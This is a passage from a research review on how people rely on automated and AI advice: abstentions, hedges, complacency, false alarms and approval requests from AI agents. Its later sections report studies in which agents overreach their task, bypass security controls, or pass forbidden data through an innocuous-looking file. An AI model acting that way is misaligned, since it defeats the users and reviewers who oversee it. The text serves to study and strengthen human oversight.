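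The abstentions may have kept acceptance from falling rather than raised it. When self-rated experts had chosen a poor answer, they initially accepted the AI's advice at similar rates in both groups, 60.6 per cent with the abstaining AI and 56.7 per cent with the one that always advised. After the first abstention, or the equivalent point in the other group, the rates were 67.2 and 41.4 per cent. This later difference between the groups was significant, but the decline in the always-advised group fell just short of significance (p = 0.082). The last two questions came from a separate set, so the questions themselves could explain some of the decline.

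This experiment does not isolate the effect of an abstention, because the groups also read different instructions. The group that would see abstentions was told that the AI advised only when its input would be "highly valuable", and that any advice it gave was "high-confidence". No group saw abstentions without this explanation, or read it without then seeing abstentions. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that self-rated experts in both groups accepted advice at similar rates before the first abstention, which suggests that the instructions alone did not cause the effect. The instructions could still have changed how people interpreted the abstentions. Everyone in the abstention group also saw two abstentions, so the effect of a single one is unknown.

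Second, on those two questions, the always-advised group received rather unhelpful advice where the other group received none. The AI recommended a second good answer even to people who had already chosen a good one. Over the first six questions, it disagreed with participants in the always-advised group about three times on average, compared with once in the abstention group. Self-rated experts may have grown tired of needless contradiction. Wolczynski and colleagues doubt this because people who had experienced more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice, but that check covered only 55 people.

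It is also unclear whether the self-rated experts relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards. They were right more often on the last two questions, but the AI's advice was always good, so accepting more of it could only help. An experiment that included wrong advice could show whether they had also become more willing to accept it.

Accuracy was lower while the AI was abstaining. On the four questions that included the abstentions, 83 per cent of participants' final answers were good, compared with 91 per cent in the always-advised group. Over the last six questions, self-rated experts with the abstaining AI gave about as many good answers as those who always received advice, because they made up the early loss later. The other participants averaged nearly half a good answer fewer. These figures are a worst case for abstention, because the AI withheld good advice at random. A system that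 mostly withheld bad advice could improve decisions on those questions as well.

A system can also abstain with more than a bare "No advice available." *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an AI agent name the information or permission it lacks and offer a next step, such as a specific question to the user. The evaluation tested how well this blocks hazardous actions, but not how it affects people's reliance.

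### Answers with a hedge

A system can also give an answer with a warning that it may be wrong. In a similar setup, Bondi's participants were about three percentage points less accurate when they saw both the notice of abstention and the AI's prediction than when they saw the notice alone. People can still be influenced by a doubtful answer if they see it, even with a warning.

Hedges from language models can reduce over-reliance. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and everyone could consult other sources. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than participants who saw its answers without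 hedges. Impersonal phrases such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers added the hedges to right and wrong answers alike. If the hedges had increased rejections of both equally, accuracy would not have changed, since the AI was right exactly half the time. The hedges must have increased rejections of wrong answers more, perhaps by prompting people to check. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some remained. People who cannot check an answer elsewhere might benefit less.

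The exact wording matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People ignored answers with the weakest phrase almost as if the system had abstained. They relied on answers with no expression of certainty ("I would answer it's") as much as on those with "I'm fairly sure". If a system hedges only occasionally, people may therefore read its other answers as fairly confident.

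A much larger experiment found that indicating low confidence had only a small effect on how accurate people thought an answer was. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers came with an indication of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence about how far sources agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62.

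The two results are hard to compare because Warren and colleagues asked participants for ratings, not decisions. A label below a complete and fluent answer may also be easier to overlook than a doubtful opening phrase. People also disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, a belief that gives users little reason to check it again.

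Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer had been correct. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 points when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points when the AI had indicated high confidence and by 0.41 points when it had indicated low confidence. Part of this gap may arise because high confidence had already raised trust, so it had further to fall.

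Reducing over-reliance can increase under-reliance. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a language model's output made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject correct ones. The value of a hedge therefore depends on how often the hedged answers are wrong.

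## Long runs without failure and the effect of experiencing one

An operator who checks a system that is working properly spends time and finds nothing. After many such checks, the operator may start to skip them, and may then miss a rare silent failure. Complacency usually develops this way, and each step can seem sensible at the time.

### How complacency develops

Suppose an operator reviews a system's diagnoses one by one. A check takes 5 seconds, and catching a wrong diagnosis saves 10 minutes of work. The operator starts with a Beta(49, 1) belief about the system's accuracy, and so expects one diagnosis in 50 to be wrong. A check then saves 600 / 50 = 12 seconds on average, more than the 5 it takes. After 70 correct diagnoses, the operator expects one in 120 to be wrong, so a check saves an average of 5 seconds, the same time it takes. After one more correct diagnosis, a check takes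 more time than the operator expects it to save.

If the true error rate is one diagnosis in 100, the operator should keep checking, because each check still saves 6 seconds on average. But the chance of seeing no errors in the first 70 cases is 0.99⁷⁰, or 49 per cent, so about half of all operators in this position would stop checking too early, even though their reasoning was sound.

An operator who does not check an AI system's output will take most silent failures for successes, so their confidence in the system keeps rising and they have trouble discovering their mistake. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) argue in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that skipping checks also rarely has consequences, which encourages people to skip more.

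Other work can also draw operators' attention away from checking automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator in which automation monitored the aircraft's systems and sometimes missed a malfunction. They detected these silent failures very efficiently when that was their only task, but many did much worse when they also had to steer and manage fuel by hand. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

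### Steady and changing reliability

In the 1993 paper, people detected substantially more of the automation's failures when its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes than when it stayed constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail what was probably the first of the two experiments in that paper. The 24 participants were aged 19 to 43. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, each shown by a pointer drifting away from the middle of a gauge. If the automation detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the automation corrected it. If not, the light stayed green, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault disappeared by itself.

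For some participants, the automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block. For others, it always detected 9, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9. Everyone knew that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

In the first block, people with constant and alternating reliability detected the automation's failures about equally well. In all 11 later blocks, those with alternating reliability did better. Their detection rate exceeded 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate remained low. During the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without changing the green light. The constant-reliability group then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the alternating-reliability group.

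People whose automation consistently missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were about as complacent as those whose automation consistently missed two, and the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were so small that only a large difference would have shown up, but the result suggests that frequent failures do not necessarily keep people alert. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would form a fixed opinion of steady automation early on.

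Another possible reason is that a malfunction that went unnoticed left no trace. Someone who noticed two of the seven failures in a block had no way of knowing about the other five, and could reasonably have thought the automation quite good. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays and failed to notice the automation's misses, which are silent, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

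### Failures met in training

A trainer can make sure that people find out about a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether this makes people less complacent. They recruited 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students were not professional operators but had spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand.

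Students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. They had two other small tasks at the same time.

The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail. In one group, the aid then announced all ten faults during training. In the other, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenters gave feedback on how well the students had detected the faults. In the main session, the aid worked properly for the first nine faults, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

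| | Warned only | Warned, and met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced silent failures in training monitored the system more closely and were far more likely to notice the next one. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference at the first missed fault is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

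The warned-only group also improved sharply between the first missed fault and the second. The other group did equally well on both, so the second fault was probably not much easier to notice. Most of the warned-only students seem to have learned from one silent failure during normal work what they had not learned from the warning. But they learned it by letting a reading such as the spacecraft's oxygen or pressure drift far out of range, which a real operator could not safely allow.

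They applied the lesson only to the kind of failure they had met. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and both usually followed the one that was wrong. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment from the same laboratory with the opposite result. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

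This matches the behaviour of Sanchez's participants, who learned to expect one kind of error and mostly missed the other. It seems to conflict with the experiments in which one faulty gauge reduced trust in all the others. People may lower their opinion of a whole system after a failure but change only the check that would have caught it. Bahner and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results cannot confirm this. They recommend that training include failures of every main function.

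### Checking after good and bad experience

Manzey and colleagues ran a larger experiment to examine how long the effect of a failure lasts. The 88 participants, again engineering students, worked in four groups of 22 and supervised the same kind of life-support system. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that students first had to pass a 45-minute test of their skill at managing faults by hand. The experimenters then told them that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always check its diagnosis before accepting it.

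For two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. For the other two, it was right. The aid then gave a run of correct diagnoses, over either 30 minutes or two hours, before a wrong one at the end. The numbers of students who followed this last diagnosis were as follows:

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
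| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, 20 per cent of students with no earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5 per cent of those who had experienced one. The difference is significant, but it comes from only 11 people, and the true gap could be from about 2 to 29 percentage points.

The benefit of an earlier failure also comes mostly from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups with and without an earlier failure differed by only one student. The benefit may have faded over the two hours, but the groups are too small to establish this.

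The students' checking is better evidence that the effect lasted. In the two-hour sessions, those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0 per cent. The gap did not narrow significantly during the session.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure, was still low after five correct diagnoses, and returned to roughly its starting level after about 20. Even then, they went on checking the aid almost perfectly.

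Ebinger's drivers, by contrast, went back to their videos within minutes of a swerve. The students had been clearly told to check every diagnosis, knew which readings to open and could open them in a few clicks. They also experienced the failure on their first real case, before they had formed a habit of skipping checks. Drivers have to watch the road continuously, so their checking has no clear start or end. A failure may have a more lasting effect when people have a short, definite check to do.

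The students could also easily tell that the aid had failed. If they accepted a wrong diagnosis, the repair did not work and the warning light stayed red. In the 1992 flight simulation, a malfunction that nobody noticed went away on its own. This may be why one failure improved checking in Berlin, while seven failures every ten minutes did not prevent complacency in the flight simulator.

Students were not significantly more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Of 44 students, 6 followed it after five correct diagnoses and 5 after twenty. This counts against the idea that complacency simply grows with every success. But two hours is a short time, and Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years outside the laboratory.

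People may also check less because they have learned to check efficiently, not because they are complacent. In their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, those who used an aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, yet still opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary ones. The most complex faults were an exception. Students could verify these only by trying out control actions and watching the effect, and those with the most highly automated aid often skipped this step.

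### Looking at the evidence and missing it

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

These 11 might have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid anyway, or not taken in what they were looking at. The time they spent on each reading suggests the second. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because something did not fit, whereas students who followed it did not.

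The second experiment tested this more directly. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis:

- 6 had not opened all the necessary readings.
- 4 had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
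- 1 had opened them all and reported them correctly, but could not give a clear reason for following the aid.

Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which the students checked the readings but no longer paid attention to the results.

Three of the four wrongly said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right. It was much too low. They may have seen what they expected to see, or they may have read the number correctly and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis, since the questions came after the decision. Four people are too few to tell which happened, though the timing data from the first experiment make a pure memory error less likely.

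Either way, a record of which screens an operator opened can make their supervision look better than it is. If an organisation requires staff to open the evidence before approving an AI's recommendation, they may click more without examining the evidence much more closely. Asking staff to write down the critical reading before they see the recommendation might work better, but neither experiment tested this.

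### What an announced fallback may teach

All these failures were silent or misleading, and people who discovered one learned that they could not leave the checking to the system. If the system announces a fallback, people might instead learn that they can. A car that has alerted the driver each time it ran into difficulty may lead the driver to conclude that it always will, and that there is no need to watch the road in between. None of the experiments covered here tested this hypothesis directly.

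The conclusion would be reasonable if the driver noticed every failure, but announced fallbacks are much easier to notice than silent failures. Suppose a system gets into difficulty 20 times. It announces 10 of these and fails silently in the other 10, of which the operator notices only one. The operator has seen 11 problems, 10 of them announced, and may believe that the system announces 91 per cent of its problems, when it actually announces 50 per cent.

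Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Bahner's warned-only group. Those students had seen the aid flag all ten faults in training and nine more in the main session. When it then failed to flag one, 80 per cent of them did not notice. Students who had seen it fail to flag two of their first ten faults did far better. But the alarms signalled faults in the life-support system, whereas a fallback concerns the automation's own limits. There was also no group without alarms, so the alarms may not have made anyone less watchful.

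The 2006 experiment also fits the hypothesis, although it shows students failing to learn rather than learning something harmful. Its wrong diagnoses always came with an alarm, and students who encountered them did not monitor the periods without alarms any more closely.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) offers more indirect support. Its 192 participants used an air traffic control simulation with two layers of automation, a simpler one that drew attention to information and a more advanced one that did more of the work. According to the paper, the simpler layer can help people when the advanced one fails, but can do harm if both fail at once. People who get used to a helpful signal may be worse off when it does not come. This might be a risk for Correa-Jullian's drivers, who trusted a car more after it had warned them of a fault.

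There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. A fallback reminds operators that the system has limits, and an operator who has never seen one may not think about those limits. Kraus's drivers trusted the car less for a short time after a safe stop. The 1992 flight simulation suggests that changes in how well a system performs can keep people alert, and a fallback is a very noticeable change. But that experiment varied the number of silent failures, so people had more to find in some blocks than in others.

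A direct test would need three groups. The first would use a system that works without incident, the second would see it announce a fallback, and the third would discover a silent failure. All three would then face the same new silent failure. If the second group detected it less often than the first, that would support the hypothesis. If the second group detected it more often than the first but less often than the third, that would suggest that seeing a fallback has the same effect as discovering a failure, only weaker.

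### Sceptical instructions and reliance drills

Telling people to stay sceptical would be much simpler than exposing them to failures. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction with 131 lay participants, 61 of them students in a laboratory and 70 recruited online. Some sorted geometric shapes into categories by rules they did not know, and others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or fake.

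Participants first classified images alone, then classified the same images in a second session with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the advice, so they knew which pieces were wrong. The quality of the advice dropped substantially in the middle of the session and then recovered. Before this session, one group read an instruction to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice critically, while the other read neutral information. The three best performers won a bonus.

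The sceptical instruction made performance worse. Participants in both groups also reported more trust and less distrust after the period of bad advice, although Peters and Scharlau had expected the reverse. Perhaps people did not realise the advice was bad. They had no easy way to check it with either the unknown rules or the fake pictures, whereas the Berlin students knew which readings would reveal a wrong diagnosis. Someone who is told to be sceptical but cannot tell good advice from bad will reject some of both, and will perform worse as a result whenever the advice is better than their own judgement.

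Organisations could instead arrange for people to experience failures safely. *Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems with Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes drills in which an organisation deliberately gives staff flawed AI advice and observes whether they recognise the mistakes. The drills are mainly meant to find where people rely on AI too much, but the Berlin results suggest that they could also improve people's checking.

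Drills would be most useful where errors are rare but serious. If one diagnosis in 1,000 is wrong and a missed error wastes ten hours, a five-second check saves 36 seconds on average. But an operator could work for weeks without seeing any reason to check. A planted error gives them a reason without the harm of a real one, as long as someone intercepts the bad advice before anyone acts on it.

The experiments also suggest how to design a drill. Staff need to learn afterwards that the advice was wrong, or they will mistake a missed error for another success. The errors should vary, because people who have experienced only wrong diagnoses may still overlook a missing alarm. If announced fallbacks do teach people to wait for announcements, some drills should omit the announcement. Organisations should measure how often staff reject good advice as well as bad.

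Even a well-designed drill will not work for everyone. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong automated advice, and in Berlin, 2 of the 44 students who had already experienced a failure still followed it. Passing one drill is also weak evidence that a person reliably notices errors. Someone who overlooks one wrong answer in five has an 80 per cent chance of passing a single drill, but only an 11 per cent chance of passing ten in a row.

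## Frequent fallbacks and the operator's response

A fallback can warn the operator that a case needs attention. But if most fallbacks turn out to be unnecessary, the operator may start to ignore them or approve whatever the system proposes. Even an accurate system can produce many unnecessary fallbacks when real problems are rare.

### Why most fallbacks can be unnecessary

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, of which 20 need a person. It falls back on 95 per cent of those 20 and on 10 per cent of the other 980. That makes 19 necessary fallbacks and 98 unnecessary ones, so only 16 per cent of the 117 fallbacks were necessary. In general,

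share of fallbacks that are necessary = b h / (b h + (1 − b) f)

where b is the share of cases that need a person (the base rate), h is the share of those cases on which the system falls back, and f is the share of the other cases on which it falls back. With h at 95 per cent and f at 10 per cent, the result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Cases that need a person (of 1,000) | Fallbacks | Share necessary |
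|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102 | 2% |
| 5 | 104 | 5% |
| 20 | 117 | 16% |
| 100 | 185 | 51% |

Improving a system can therefore make its fallbacks less informative. If an update reduces the cases that need a person from 20 to 5 but leaves h and f unchanged, the operator still sees 104 fallbacks, and 95 per cent of them are unnecessary.

Designers can also change how readily the system falls back. Suppose it gives every case a risk score and falls back when the score passes a threshold. If the scores of both kinds of case follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well the system tells them apart. Signal detection theory calls this distance d′ ("d-prime"), and in the example it is 2.93. Moving the threshold changes h and f but not d′:

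| Share of necessary cases caught | Fallbacks | Share necessary | Necessary cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 289 | 7% | 0.2 |
| 95% | 117 | 16% | 1 |
| 80% | 34 | 47% | 4 |
| 50% | 12 | 86% | 10 |

A stricter threshold prevents most unnecessary fallbacks, but the system then handles more cases that it should have handed over to the operator. Only a system with a higher d′ can reduce both kinds of error.

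An operator may have good reason to respond even if most fallbacks are unnecessary. If checking a fallback takes one minute and catching a real problem saves 30, responding saves time overall as long as more than 1 in 30 fallbacks (3.3 per cent) are necessary. If 16 per cent are necessary, each response saves almost four minutes on average, after subtracting the minute spent checking. But an operator who sees only a few fallbacks may not realise this. At the 16 per cent rate, there is a 17 per cent chance that ten fallbacks in a row are unnecessary.

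### Compliance and reliance

Following Meyer (2001), alarm researchers distinguish complying with a signal from relying on its absence. False alarms give people a reason to comply less with signals, while misses give them a reason to rely less on the absence of one. An unnecessary fallback corresponds to a false alarm, and a silent failure corresponds to a miss.

An operator who knew the figures in the example would comply with fallbacks and rely on the system the rest of the time. The chance that a case needs a person is 16 per cent when there is a fallback and about 0.1 per cent (1 in 883) when there isn't.

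In practice, false alarms seem to affect both responses. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, by Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, describes a 2007 experiment in which Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared automation prone to false alarms with automation prone to misses. The paper swaps the terms "compliance" and "reliance", but in Meyer's sense of them, false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. This may be because people notice false alarms more easily, as Foroughi and colleagues found, and so lose faith in the whole system.

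Sanchez's younger participants, by contrast, kept checking alarms after false ones but relaxed when the system was silent. If unnecessary fallbacks make operators warier in general, the operators may catch more silent failures but spend more time doing so. If operators respond like Sanchez's younger participants, frequent fallbacks may leave them less watchful when silent failures happen.

### Cry-wolf effects

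People show a cry-wolf effect if they respond less often, or more slowly, to an alarm that has often been false. Zuniga and colleagues looked for this effect in an experiment for the US Naval Research Laboratory. Sixty students operated a simulated mine, earning three minerals a second by keeping the mouse on a moving box. They could earn 100 more by switching to a hidden window and pressing a key when a cart there was full, but lost 50 if they pressed it too early. A chime was supposed to sound when the cart was full, but it sometimes sounded when the cart wasn't full and sometimes failed to sound when it was.

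Each student used one of four alarm systems, all with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.32. At one extreme, the alarm caught 67 per cent of full carts and sounded falsely 3 per cent of the time, while at the other it caught 91 per cent and sounded falsely 15 per cent of the time. Students checked the cart after about 97 per cent of chimes, with no significant difference between the groups. When there was no chime, they checked about as often with systems that missed many carts as with systems that missed few.

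Zuniga and colleagues conclude that people responded to how often the alarm sounded rather than how accurate it was. But if people check after almost every chime, more chimes will lead to more checks. They also had little reason to ignore a chime. A two-second look used up about 6 minerals and could earn 100, so it was worthwhile if more than 6 per cent of chimes were correct, and most were. The experiment is evidence against a cry-wolf effect when checking is quick and most alarms are right. It has less bearing on a system where 84 per cent of fallbacks are unnecessary, or on one where fallbacks take several minutes to resolve.

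Hospitals are a harder test because staff are busy and alerts interrupt their work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes alert fatigue, in which excessive or redundant warnings make medical staff less responsive to critical ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) reports that primary-care clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones. The study found no evidence that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert, so repetition may reduce responsiveness more than long exposure does.

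Overriding an alert is sometimes right, as when a clinician has already considered a drug interaction, decided to monitor the patient, and then sees the same warning again. To measure the harm from overrides, researchers need to know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

There is less evidence on unnecessary takeover requests. In Kraus's study, drivers' trust did not recover after a second request, but that finding rests on little data. None of the driving experiments covered here compared necessary with unnecessary requests over many trips. Gershon's drivers had frequent handovers and usually responded quickly, but an average over a month cannot show whether they became slower.

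A cry-wolf effect may also look different in a car. A clinician can dismiss an alert and carry on, whereas a driver who ignores a takeover request risks a crash or having the car stop. Drivers tired of unnecessary requests might take the wheel without properly looking at the road, or stop using the automation, and counting ignored requests would miss both reactions.

### Approval requests from AI agents

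AI agents that run commands, edit files or send messages often pause to ask the user for approval. This is a fallback, because the agent hands a decision to a person. Developers often tie the pause to a type of action, such as running a command, rather than to any sign of trouble, so most of these requests are likely to be harmless.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. These figures don't establish that users are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent.

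Anthropic also tested people on a request they should have refused. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

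The decline looks like a cry-wolf effect, though testers who had dealt with more than 50 requests may have differed from the others in other ways, such as working speed. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

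Combining the automated check with human approval would have helped very little, because the testers approved almost everything. They had rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

### Approval and experience

Reviewers of AI-written code also approve more of it as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. These reviewers are in a similar position to an operator responding to a fallback, but their reviews are not fallbacks because they take place whether or not the agent has had difficulty.

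The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of people's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers did not simply become more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were inspecting the code less carefully. Part of their evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also raise approval rates and give reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, so some of the rise in approvals may have been justified.

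Experienced users of agents may also change how they supervise instead of supervising less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

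Watching for signs of trouble could be a better use of attention than approving every step, but only if the user notices them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users to each rate descriptions of five out of 23 kinds of failure by AI agents. Users expected the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. These included bypassing a security control and taking a consequential action without asking.

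Users rated asking for approval unnecessarily among the least severe of the behaviors described, with an average of 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing a security control. These ratings don't show that an agent should ask whenever it is in doubt, because users rated each description on its own. One unnecessary question does little harm, but after a hundred of them the user can learn to stop reading.

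People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe than those who had not, and said they were more willing to delegate again. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, experiencing a failure made students check more. The two findings are compatible if people learn how to deal with a failure, and Mittal's participants described changing their instructions and reviewing the agent's work more. Selection may also have affected the result, because Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, and people who had suffered a serious failure may have given up on agents.

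When people are asked how they would supervise an AI, they usually want to check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly computer science students, saw an AI's answers to seven questions about videos. After each answer, they rated their trust and said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but verify the result, or delegate the task fully. Even when trust was high, they chose to verify or reject in 79.3 per cent of cases.

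These were only stated intentions to verify, and choosing to verify carried no penalty. The intentions also weakened during the session. With each additional task, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation rose by about 22 per cent, even after allowing for changes in trust. Chiatti and colleagues cannot tell whether this came from learning, tiredness or growing familiarity. If this also happens in daily use, users may supervise less without reporting more trust.

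Salerno and colleagues found a similar gap between intention and habit among software practitioners. They interviewed 18 people and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, but 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. Respondents could select more than one answer and may have overestimated their own care. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only 3 of 16 people read requests carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the requests.

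### When frequent requests help

Frequent fallbacks are most likely to support oversight when most of them are necessary and the operator understands them, sees what is at stake, and has enough time to read them and make a decision that changes what the system does. Otherwise, the operator is likely to start approving them routinely. Researchers have tested only some of these conditions, mostly in sessions of less than half an hour.

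In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when more of the approval requests they receive are necessary. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or deny each action. For another, an automated filter allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action.

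| | Approved every action | Automated filter | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of requests about out-of-scope actions | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Raising the share of necessary requests from 39 to 70 per cent did not help people block more out-of-scope actions. But 39 per cent is already much higher than the 16 per cent in the example above, and 18 requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue. The experiment did not test a rise from 1 to 70 per cent over months of use.

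The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest out-of-scope actions. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions when the assistant asked. People who ask to be consulted therefore do not necessarily decide carefully. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Some approvals may also have been sensible. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as out of scope because nobody had requested it. A user might welcome that call, but probably wouldn't want the assistant to read private messages, which 74 per cent of the own-rules group approved when asked.

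More informative requests have a clearer benefit. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny 12 actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which sounds harmless, but the agent has filled it with raw invoice data. Participants saw one of four kinds of request:

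| Information in the request | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

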